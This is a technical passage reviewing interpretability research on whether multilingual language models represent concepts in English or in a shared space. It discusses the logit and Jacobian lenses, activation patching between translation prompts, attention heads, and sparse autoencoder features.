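Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) take a stronger view in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the language of the prompt. They had four models write 720 sentences each, rather than single words, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens before the model wrote it. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Mandarin is a useful case because none of its words are spelled the same in English. Aya, which scored lowest, was trained on the most languages of the four.

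The English words were mostly nouns and verbs. In Aya and Llama, function words such as prepositions and articles rarely passed through English. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed *water*, *lake* and *sun*, but no English word for *du* or *le*. This seems to me to count against the idea that the model literally writes an English sentence and then translates it, since an English sentence would also need *the* and *of*. It fits better with a model that selects content in a shared space and grammar in the language it is writing.

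Schut and colleagues also used *steering vectors*, which a researcher adds to the residual stream to push the model towards a topic such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that if the space were universal, vectors from all languages should have worked about equally well. But English vectors could work best even in a universal space. A model that has seen far more English may represent English sentences more precisely, so a vector computed from them would be a better estimate of the same shared direction. Other results in the paper suggest that languages share much of the representation. When they blended the state for "the capital of Canada" in English with the state for the same phrase in Dutch, the answer generally stayed correct while its language changed.

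In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language a model leans towards depends on the languages in its training data. They compared Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, with two models that had seen much more Japanese. Swallow is a version of Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Many Japanese words take several tokens, so the researchers calculated each word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

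On Japanese tasks, Llama 2's middle layers decoded to English, Swallow's to a mixture of both languages, and LLM-jp's mostly to Japanese. The logit lens therefore does not produce English in every model. LLM-jp's middle layers also favoured Japanese when the model was about to write Chinese, and English when it was about to write French. A model with one fixed language of thought would not switch like this. The pattern makes more sense if the state combines a concept with some information about the target language, and the lens returns the nearest well-trained word.

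One observation fits the "thinking in English" view better. Zhong and colleagues asked the models about facts that differ between cultures, such as the month when the Japanese school year begins. The middle layers gave answers that suited the culture of the internal language, and later layers corrected them. If the lens were only attaching an English label to a neutral concept, the month should still have been right. However, the set of questions was small, and a model might instead start from the most common answer in its training data and adjust it as it processes the rest of the question.

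The pattern extends beyond short answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues studied reasoning models in 11 languages and found that their internal predictions develop similarly across languages and broadly follow English. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* disputes that models think in English, partly because some now do better in other languages than in English on certain tasks.

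Both sides agree on what the lens shows but disagree about what kind of state produces it. Activation patching can test that question more directly.

### Pictures, sums and code

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends the question to inputs that are not in a human language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines knowledge from separate regions for sight, sound and other senses. The hypothesis is that a language model likewise places inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever their form, and that the logit lens can decode this shared space into the model's main training language.

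Sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar states in the middle layers. English words also appeared in the logit lens when models processed arithmetic and code, when the vision-language model LLaVA processed images, and when the audio model SALMONN processed sound. Interventions with English words could steer the output correspondingly even when the input was not English.

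A French and a Chinese sentence may share a state because both have a noun as the subject. Comparing images with words helps rule out this kind of explanation, because a photograph has no grammar. If a photograph of a lemon and the word "lemon" lead to similar states, the similarity is unlikely to come from the grammar of the input. However, the model could still be captioning the picture and then working with the caption. Developers also build models such as LLaVA by training a connection from an image system into an existing language model, so the states for images are likely to end up near those for words.

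### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a lens based on how a small change to a middle-layer state would affect the model's output, at the current position or later in the text (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

If *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, then for one prompt the effect of a small change is a table of derivatives, called a *Jacobian*. Each entry states how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in *h*(ℓ, *t*) does. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over a thousand prompts, and over all pairs of positions in which *t′* is the same as *t* or comes later:

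*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

This method reads a state by multiplying it by *J*(ℓ) and then decoding the result as the logit lens does. The logit lens is the special case in which multiplying by *J*(ℓ) leaves the state unchanged.

The averaging lets the lens detect intermediate concepts. In a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a state standing for spiders pushes the model towards "8". In most other prompts, the same state would instead make the model more likely to mention spiders at some point, so after averaging the lens reads "spider". Gurnee and colleagues found *spider* in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When they swapped the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the model answered "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer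 matching the new concept 70% of the time. The tuned lens tends to miss these intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the final answer early.

In the paper's Chinese example, the model has to give the opposite of 小 ("small"). The lens showed *big* and *bigger* in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer 大 and the word *Chinese*. Swapping *big* and *bigger* for *long* and *longer* changed the answer to 长 ("long"). The swap goes further than the logit lens results because it shows that the model uses the directions the lens labels in English. Gurnee and colleagues write that the model "in some sense" thinks in English here, and separately represents which language to answer in. But the swap would have had the same effect if the direction stood for bigness in every language and was just closest to the English word.

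Other examples in the paper seem less centered on English. One part of an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers responds to the concept of water, which the lens decodes as *water*, *água*, *eau* and *вод*, together with common French words such as *avec* and *dans*. Its output promotes *eau*. So the model appears to combine a concept with an indication of the language to produce the French word.

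### Fluent text without the concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model needs these states to write grammatically. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for *Spanish* with the one for *French* while the model processed the question. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. *Spanish* appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the information was present each time, but the model used it only for some of them. The pattern was nearly the same in all eight passages tested.

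In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model still wrote fluently, but it tended towards generic continuations that ignored the wider context. Its score hardly changed on CoLA, which tests whether it can judge if English sentences are acceptable. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about spiders, fell almost to zero.

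This looks like a separation of grammar from thought, but the other tasks do not divide along that line:

| Hardly affected | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translation |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Writing sonnets |
| Multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects | Answering trivia questions without choices |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Analogies and multi-step reasoning |

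The left column includes factual multiple-choice questions, which need knowledge of the world, and the right column includes translation, a heavily linguistic task. Gurnee and colleagues describe the split as one between automatic and flexible processing. In the left-hand tasks, the model mostly chooses or finds something, while in the right-hand tasks it must produce an answer from something it has inferred. The result is also a single dissociation, because removing these directions spared grammar but no matching intervention damaged grammar and spared reasoning.

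Comparing the lens with a probe gives better evidence about grammar. When the model read a sentence in the past tense, a probe for tense responded strongly, even after the researchers had removed the lens directions from the probe. The word *past* was far down the lens's list, yet the model still continued such passages in the correct tense. When the question asked for the tense directly, *past* did appear. Information about grammatical form can therefore guide what the model writes without being a concept that the model is ready to name. The lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and many of the features outside them concerned syntax and other details of the text.

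The lens has only one direction for each token, so it showed the idea of blackmail only as *black* and photosynthesis only as *phot*. A concept like *Waldeinsamkeit* would be even harder to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 whole words, which handled longer words better but sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method favours directions whose effects grow consistently through the layers, so it could miss a concept that the model handles differently in each context.

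The lens is designed to find states that the model can put into words, so it cannot show that all of the model's concepts are wordlike. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether they are, but suggest that words may have a special role because a language model can only produce tokens. If so, they predict that models that can also generate images may develop a visual counterpart.

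## Transplanting activations between prompts

When the logit lens decodes a middle-layer state as *flower* on the way to 花, the state could stand for the English word or for flowers in any language. A researcher can test this by moving the state into a prompt about something else, in other languages, and checking what the model writes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did so with word-translation prompts like those that Wendler and colleagues had used with the lens. Each prompt gives five examples before the word to be translated. For a lemon, from French to Chinese, the last line is:

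Français: "citron" - 中文: "

The model should continue with 柠檬. Many concepts have more than one name, so the researchers looked up all the possible words for each concept in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added up the probabilities of their first tokens.

### Language first, then the concept

Dumas and colleagues used pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, the *donor* prompt is for translating the German word *Buch* ("book") into Italian, and the *recipient* prompt is for translating the French word *citron* ("lemon") into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the donor's last token, the opening quotation mark, to the matching token in the recipient. They did this one layer at a time in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and averaged the results over 200 pairs.

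| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon (recipient) | Chinese (recipient) |
| 12–16 | *limone* | Lemon (recipient) | Italian (donor) |
| 17–31 | *libro* | Book (donor) | Italian (donor) |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied state encodes the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The model still answers with the word for "lemon" because its later layers get that concept from the recipient prompt.

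Patching before layer 12 has no effect, even though the donor and recipient prompts differ in everything but their format. Dumas and colleagues also tried donor prompts whose examples paired random words in random languages, which left no task to infer. Patching activations from these prompts into layers 0 to 11 did no harm either. In those layers, the activation at the quotation mark seems to encode little more than the fact that an answer belongs there.

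The table lacks one combination, the donor's concept in the recipient's language, which would be 书 (Chinese for "book"). To get it, the researchers moved the patch to the word being translated. They copied the state at the end of *Buch* over the state at the end of *citron*, at a chosen layer and every later one, so that the model could not get the concept of lemon from a later layer. 书 then became highly probable if the patch began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. Starting the patch later didn't work because the last position had already received the concept of lemon.

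### Two hypotheses and an average

These results show that a patch can change the language and leave the concept alone, or the reverse. They do not show that the model has one concept of a book for all languages. Dumas and colleagues set out two hypotheses that both fit:

- *Independent.* The state at *Buch* stands for a book, whatever the language. The model works out which language to answer in and then expresses the concept in it.
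- *Entangled.* The state at *Buch* stands for a book-in-German. To answer in Chinese, the model needs machinery for translating from German to Chinese in particular.

To handle ten languages, a model would need 90 translation mechanisms under the entangled hypothesis, one for each ordered pair, but only ten ways of putting a concept into words under the independent hypothesis. A model with billions of parameters might have room for all 90, so this difference does not show which hypothesis is correct.

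If the two kinds of information are independent, the state for concept *C* in language *ℓ* could be a simple sum:

*z*(*C*, *ℓ*) = *z*(*C*) + *z*(*ℓ*)

The two parts would lie in separate subspaces, so that changing one leaves the other as it was. Averaging the states for the same concept in *k* languages then gives

average = *z*(*C*) + (1/*k*) · (*z*(*ℓ*₁) + … + *z*(*ℓₖ*))

Averaging leaves the concept intact and mixes only the language part. Under the entangled hypothesis, there is no common *z*(*C*) to preserve. The average would blend book-in-German, book-in-Russian and so on, and Dumas and colleagues expected the model to have trouble translating it.

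They averaged activations over five donor prompts for each concept, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the result over the French word. This gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than patching from a single German donor did. As a control, they averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their example words. This brought no gain, so the improvement depends on using several languages, not just several prompts.

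Averaging across languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The clear sequence in the first experiment was less general, because the stretch of layers that produced *limone* was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. This suggests that these models determine the language and the concept at closer to the same time.

In a further experiment, the model had to write a definition instead of a single word. The prompt paired words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and the researchers patched an averaged state over the last word before the model defined it. A separate sentence-comparison model measured how close the resulting definitions were to BabelNet's. They were about as good as the definitions Llama 2 7B wrote when it saw the word itself, or slightly better. For definitions in English, no donor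 prompt contained any English. The state therefore holds enough meaning for the model to describe the thing as well as name it, although the model may have first turned the state into an English word and then defined that word.

### What the average leaves open

The averaging test is less decisive than it looks. One detail is easy to fix: Chinese was among the five input languages, and Chinese was also the language of the answer, so one donor prompt already contained 书. A more general difficulty is that averaging would also help if concepts and languages were partly entangled. Suppose the state has a third part:

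*z*(*C*, *ℓ*) = *z*(*C*) + *z*(*ℓ*) + *e*(*C*, *ℓ*)

Here *e* is the part specific to that concept in that language, such as the second meaning of an ambiguous word. Suppose *z*(*C*) has length 4, and each *e* has length 3 and points in an unrelated direction. A single donor adds interference of length 3, while an average over five languages adds only 3/√5, or about 1.3, so the concept stands out more clearly. The control fits this account because five German prompts all share the same *e*(book, German), which averaging does not shrink. Dumas and colleagues compare the average to a majority vote, which only makes sense if individual languages sometimes give the wrong concept.

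Averaging could even work with no shared component at all. Imagine a model that stores "book" separately for German and Spanish, with a connection from each store to 书:

| | German *Buch* | Spanish *libro* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book" in the German store | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Book" in the Spanish store | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score for 书 (sum of the two) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average activates both stores at half strength, and 书 scores as high as before. Real networks are not this linear, but the example shows that the entangled hypothesis does not necessarily predict failure. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* found that translations of a sentence have similar states in the middle layers. This is the better argument against separate stores, since *Buch* and *libro* have nothing in common in the table.

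In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment under stricter conditions. They used 398 nouns with human translations, including abstract nouns, and checked whole words, whereas Dumas and colleagues had checked first tokens. They also excluded English and both of the recipient's languages from the average. For most language pairs, patching the average into EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, still gave translations at least as accurate as the model's normal ones, so the effect does not depend on a donor that already contains the answer.

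Their main control was a donor that only copies an English word, as in *curtain* → *curtain*. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, this single English donor did about as well as the average of many language pairs, or somewhat worse. When the answer had to be in English, the English donor was the best early in training, with the average close behind. An average over several languages is therefore not much better than one language the model knows well. This suggests that part of the gain Dumas and colleagues found came from adding better donors to a German one.

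Körner and colleagues also had native speakers examine the answers, which showed that some of the gains did not come from better translation. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the model's normal answer, *avocado*, was marked wrong because the dataset listed *attorney*. Patching in the average changed the answer to *attorney*, since the other languages have no such ambiguity. Similarly, the model had copied French *tour* into English as *tour*, and patching changed it to *tower*. These cases are evidence of a shared meaning, because something in the average favours the sense that the languages have in common. But they are a poor measure of how well the model translates, and they are what the term *e*(*C*, *ℓ*) describes. For the rarest French and Spanish words, patching produced more errors than it removed.

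The experiments make it unlikely that the code is completely entangled, but it could still be partly entangled. They also cover a narrow range of content. Dumas and colleagues took their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words, and Körner and colleagues used only nouns. A state shared by *Buch* and *libro* may therefore include "singular noun" along with "book", and no patch in these experiments separates the two. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test language-specific concepts such as *Waldeinsamkeit*. All the donor activations also came from the same model they were patched into, and patching between separately trained models would be a harder test.

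### Separate attention heads for word and language

Dumas and colleagues needed two patch positions to change the concept and the language independently. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did so at the last position of the prompt alone, by copying the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They first looked for heads that help a model copy a whole multi-token word, such as *waxwing*, rather than its next token, and called these *concept induction heads*.

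Copying the outputs of the top 80 such heads in Llama 2 7B from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one made the model write the word from the first prompt in Chinese. *Function vector heads*, which earlier work had identified as carrying the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, had a clearly different effect. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model write the word from the German-to-Russian prompt in English. The two groups overlap, and the same head ranks first in both.

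Ablation showed a double dissociation between meaning and exact wording. Removing the concept induction heads made Llama 2 7B worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing the heads that copy token by token stopped it from copying nonsense but not from translating. It also began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, the reading disorder that Plaut and Shallice modelled. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, the least trained of the four models. The dissociation also concerns wording only as a sequence of tokens, so it is not evidence about grammar.

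In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) extended the method to whole sentences in 20 translation directions. To find heads for language, they corrupted the examples in a prompt by translating them into a mixture of languages. To find heads for meaning, they kept the right language but replaced each translation with an unrelated sentence. The overlap between the top 5% of heads for each was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 expected by chance. A little under a quarter of the heads in each set were also in the other.

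Adding the average outputs of about 1% of heads from each set made Gemma 3 12B translate without an instruction about as well as it did with one. The "meaning" outputs worked even when they came from a different pair of languages. These outputs are closer to the instruction "write something equivalent to this" than to a specific concept such as "lemon", because an average over many sentences cannot contain the content of any one of them.

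The language outputs also carry some content. When Lasnier and colleagues decoded them into vocabulary tokens, the Portuguese output gave *Brazil*, *São* and *soccer*, and the Swahili output gave *Tanzania* and *Kenya*. A model's representation of a language seems to include some of the topics its speakers write about.

### Recalling a fact in another language

In translation, the model receives a word for the concept and only has to express it in another language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the model must recall a fact. For example, the prompt "France's capital is" contains a *subject* (France) and a *relation* (capital of), and the model has to produce the *object* (Paris).

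They copied the last token's state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language and varied what the two prompts had in common. The table gives the results for Russian as percentages of the facts tested, with an example of each outcome. EuroLLM here is the 9-billion-parameter version.

| English donor | Russian recipient, in translation | Answer | EuroLLM | XGLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
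| France's capital is | The official language of France is | Париж ("Paris", in Russian) | 61.7% | 64.8% | 6.3% |
| France's capital is | The official language of France is | *French* (in English) | 9.3% | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| France's capital is | The capital of Germany is | *Berlin* (in English) | 63.5% | 51.4% | 36.1% |
| France's capital is | The capital of Germany is | Париж ("Paris", in Russian) | 4.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

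In the first row, the relation "capital of" has transferred from the donor, but the English language has not. In the third row, English has transferred but the object, Paris, has not yet, so the model looks up the capital of the recipient's country. The layers at which these answers appear show that, in EuroLLM and XGLM, the relation transfers first, then the language, then the object.

The first row is also good evidence for a shared representation, because the model can apply a relation from an English prompt to a country from a Russian prompt and answer in Russian. This evidence extends beyond picturable nouns, since "capital of" is a relation. But EuroLLM, which had no Vietnamese in its training data, combined the English relation with Vietnamese in only 3.9% of cases.

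The older model mT5 did not show this order. It processes the input with a separate network, and the network that generates the answer can use the final output of the first at every layer. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5 therefore does not need to extract the relation and the language at different stages.

In both tasks, the model selects the output language before the last position holds the answer, whether that answer is a book in translation or Paris in factual recall. In factual recall, the relation (the question being asked) comes before the language. Its counterpart in the translation experiment is the instruction to translate, which was the same in the donor and recipient prompts, so patching could not show when it arrived. Dumas and colleagues describe the order in factual recall as the opposite of their own, which is true only if the relation counts as the content.

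### English, then content, then the target language

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to a single order. The study used whole sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. Gemma 3 4B might, for instance, translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. Qian and Scherrer copied the last token's state from the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time and only while the model produced its first output token.

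A good result could mean that the donor passed on the content of the sentence, or only the output language. To tell which, Qian and Scherrer compared several donors: the same sentence, a different sentence, and an average over all the successful prompts. They also tried adding the average difference between successful and failing prompts. Only the same-sentence donor holds the content of the sentence being tested.

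When the donor prompt asked for English and the recipient asked for another language, all four donors began to work at the same point, between layers 15 and 16 of Gemma. With each donor, the output's similarity to the correct English translation rose there by about 20 points or more, on a 100-point scale based on overlapping characters and words. Donors with a different sentence worked as well as those with the same sentence. The state at layer 16 therefore passes on the instruction to write English, while the model still takes the content from the recipient's source sentence.

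The content transferred one layer later. In pairs with the same output language, where no language switch was possible, the same-sentence donor beat the different-sentence donor by 0.43 points at layer 16 and 4.43 points at layer 17. The effect was larger for multiple-choice questions about a passage. With a donor from the same passage in a language the model knew better, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a donor from another passage, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. However, the donor activations may have carried only the letter of the right answer rather than a concept.

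If the donor asked for a language such as Chinese, Hindi or Russian, the output language generally did not switch until about layer 22 to 24. Two other models followed the same sequence:

| First layer with an effect | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Other output language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama the changes were gradual, so its first two stages are harder to separate.

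Qian and Scherrer interpret the early stage as a default, in which the model first leans towards English and switches later if the prompt calls for another language. Ablations by Lasnier and colleagues support this. Removing 1% of the language heads left Gemma 3 12B unable to keep to French or Hindi, but it still wrote English when English was the target. Qian and Scherrer also used the logit lens on translations from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, and found that the probability of English function words peaked at 47% in layer 22. This is weaker evidence because the source sentences were already in English. The default is not strictly English, because German also switched early.

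The evidence for the last stage comes from smaller effects. A Chinese donor changed the output language of a prompt asking for Khmer in 44% of cases. A Swedish donor changed a Nynorsk prompt in only 12%, and a Russian donor changed a Ukrainian prompt in 8%. The recipient's prompt still names the requested language, and later layers can read that name again. The patch also affects only the first token of a sentence, after which the model can return to the requested language. These figures therefore show when the last position can override the prompt, and the model may identify the language earlier.

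This result may be compatible with the translation experiment, in which the language came before the concept. The donor prompts there always had Italian, a widely used language in Latin script, as their output language, and Fierro and colleagues always used English donors. On Qian and Scherrer's map, such languages should switch early. Reversing the translation experiment, with Chinese as the donor's output language and Italian as the recipient's, would test this directly. If the language switched to Chinese before the concept changed, the late stage would be a feature of sentences or of the newer models, not of the language.

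The results are compatible as they stand, but they rule out language always preceding content or always following it. The order depends on the task, the languages, and whether "content" means the question or the answer. Differences in timing are also useful evidence, because if a patch at some layer transfers the language but not the concept, the two cannot be one inseparable piece of information at that position. This does not show that the concept has the same form in every language once it is present.

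### A switch without a few features behind it

Adding one average difference vector was enough to switch Gemma to English, so the signal has a simple form. Qian and Scherrer tested whether it can also be broken into simple parts. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild an activation by adding up a small number of directions, called *features*, from a large dictionary. Theirs had about 262,000 features, of which 100 to 150 were active at a time. They picked three to seven features per layer that responded to the relevant languages, then removed those for the recipient's language, added those for English, or did both.

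The feature edits left the share of English outputs at its normal 0–5%, even at four times the strength, whereas patching whole states or averages at the layer where the switch begins raised it to 76–97%. The 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the difference vector at layer 13, but only about half of it at layers 15 and 16, where the switch happens. Using 100 features raised the figure at layer 15 only from 48% to 54%.

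Closely related languages showed the reverse pattern. Fifty features accounted for 91–95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, yet editing those features did not change the output language. This second failure is weak evidence about features, because patching in the whole state hardly changed the language either.

The feature edits also failed to produce English in Qwen, although its autoencoder reconstructed only 45–73% of each activation, compared with 90–96% for Gemma. Llama's autoencoder reconstructed 26–55%, which was too low for Qian and Scherrer to run the test. A different dictionary might therefore separate the signal into features more cleanly. In Gemma, where the reconstruction is good, the switch to English is a single direction that does not break down into a handful of the available features.

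## Sparse features shared across languages

Qian and Scherrer could not switch Gemma's output language by editing a few features. In other experiments, similar edits have changed the language of an answer, its grammar or the concept it names. The conclusions researchers can draw from such edits depend on how they obtain the features.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is a direction across many neurons and each neuron contributes to many concepts. Sparse autoencoders, like those Qian and Scherrer used, are meant to recover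 those directions.

Let *x* be the residual stream at one position. The autoencoder computes an activation *fᵢ* for each feature *i*, then uses these activations to rebuild *x*:

*fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ* · *x* + *cᵢ*)

*x̂* = *b* + (sum over features *i* of *fᵢ* · *vᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* detects the feature, *vᵢ* is its direction in the residual stream, and *b* and *cᵢ* are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

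loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ · (sum of all *fᵢ*)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing *x*. The second penalises feature activations, so the network learns to reconstruct each state from few features. Developers fix the length of each *vᵢ* at 1 because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long. The penalty also makes activations smaller than they should be. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore used a variant that selects the active features and estimates their strength separately. Other variants drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations.

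For the word *citron*, the active features might stand for lemons, French and singular nouns. But the loss has no term for concepts or languages, so the autoencoder could just as well learn a single feature for lemons in French text. Researchers find out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

A feature may look meaningful without reflecting anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that autoencoders sometimes score about as well for interpretability on models with random weights as on trained models. Changing a feature and measuring the effect on the model's output is therefore better evidence of what the feature does than the label it has been given.

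### Tracing a path with transcoders

An autoencoder describes the state at one layer, but not how the model computes the next one. A *transcoder* approximates the computation of an MLP by using sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30 million features to replace the MLP neurons in every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and later ones.

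To trace a particular answer, they keep the attention patterns from the original model fixed and add an error term for whatever the features miss. Between two features there are then only multiplications by fixed weights and additions, so the contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* is

contribution = *fᵢ* · *wᵢⱼ*

where *wᵢⱼ* is the total weight of all the paths from *i* to *j*. Drawing the contributions as arrows from the input tokens to the output gives an *attribution graph*, which the researchers prune to its most important parts. The graph describes the replacement, so they test it by changing the same features in Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot show why a head attends to one word rather than another.

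### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and selected the right word. The researchers then replaced each part in turn:

| Part replaced | Position | New features | Haiku's answer |
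|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (antonym) | Last token, middle layers | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Concept (small) | The word *small*, *petit* or 小, early layers | Heat, from the word "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | Last token, first few layers | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked when swapped into French and Chinese ones. This is good evidence that the languages share them, since a feature only for English synonyms would not produce a French synonym. However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as in their original prompt, so the swap put the model in an unnatural state. The swap took effect at about four times the natural activation in all three languages.

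Lindsey and colleagues' language swap worked, unlike Qian and Scherrer's. Lindsey and colleagues used a much larger dictionary, replaced a group of features in the first few layers, and needed only a one-word answer from the model. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. So at least ten features were active in every language but had little influence on the answer in at least one of them. These counts don't measure how much of the whole computation is shared, because they cover only the parts that the researchers had already classed as multilingual.

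The features for largeness still promoted *large* and *big* more directly than the corresponding French and Chinese words, which depended more on features for producing words in those languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features are multilingual but English is the default output. Qian and Scherrer later found a similar default in whole sentences.

For a broader test, they recorded which features were active in paragraphs on many topics and in their French and Chinese translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and the first and last layers were much more language-specific. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) found a shared middle region in models trained on various mixtures of languages. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages in Latin script, English and French. Two models are too few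 to establish that overlap increases with model size, but a later study of Serbian found this trend across five models.

### Number, gender and tense

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared grammar in the middle layer of both Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages. They trained a probe for each grammatical property in each language, such as past tense in Turkish, and estimated how much each sparse feature influenced the probe. They then compared the 32 most influential features across languages.

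The overlap reached 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Llama 3 and Aya had similar overlap, so a model does not seem to need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical features. Ablating every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama 3's probes to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 64%, so a small number of features account for most of the effect.

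This shows that the probes depend on shared features, but not that the model does. To test the model, the researchers fixed a single feature at a high value while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended property, such as changing the tense from present to past, and rarely affected other properties. But one feature was not always enough, the right strength varied with the language, and some translations became nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

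These features are shared across languages, but they are still linguistic. In German, for example, the word for "spoon" is masculine and the word for "fork" is feminine, but these genders don't reflect any property of the objects. A feature for masculine gender in 15 languages represents grammatical information that helps a model choose the right word forms.

Grammatical gender is harder to distinguish from a person's gender in English, where it appears mainly in pronouns such as *he* and *she* and usually matches the gender of the person. A feature that matters in both English and German may therefore combine grammatical gender with information about people. A plural feature could similarly combine grammatical number with quantity. Sentences about a single pair of scissors would help to separate these, because *scissors* is grammatically plural even when it refers to one object.

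### Features for one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the opposite kind of feature. They scored each one by how much more active it was in one language than in others:

score = mean activation in the language − average of its mean activations in the other languages

One feature in Gemma 2 2B had a mean activation of 16.51 on Chinese sentences and 1.10 across nine other languages, which gives a score of 15.41. Japanese came second at 4.69, perhaps because it uses many Chinese characters.

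Language-specific features respond to context as well as to individual words. When a French or Korean noun followed a Spanish phrase, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun, and the French or Korean feature less active, than when the noun stood alone.

Deng and colleagues then removed the two highest-scoring features for each language from the residual stream. If *d* is a feature's direction with length 1, the new state is

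*x*′ = *x* − (*d* · *x*) *d*

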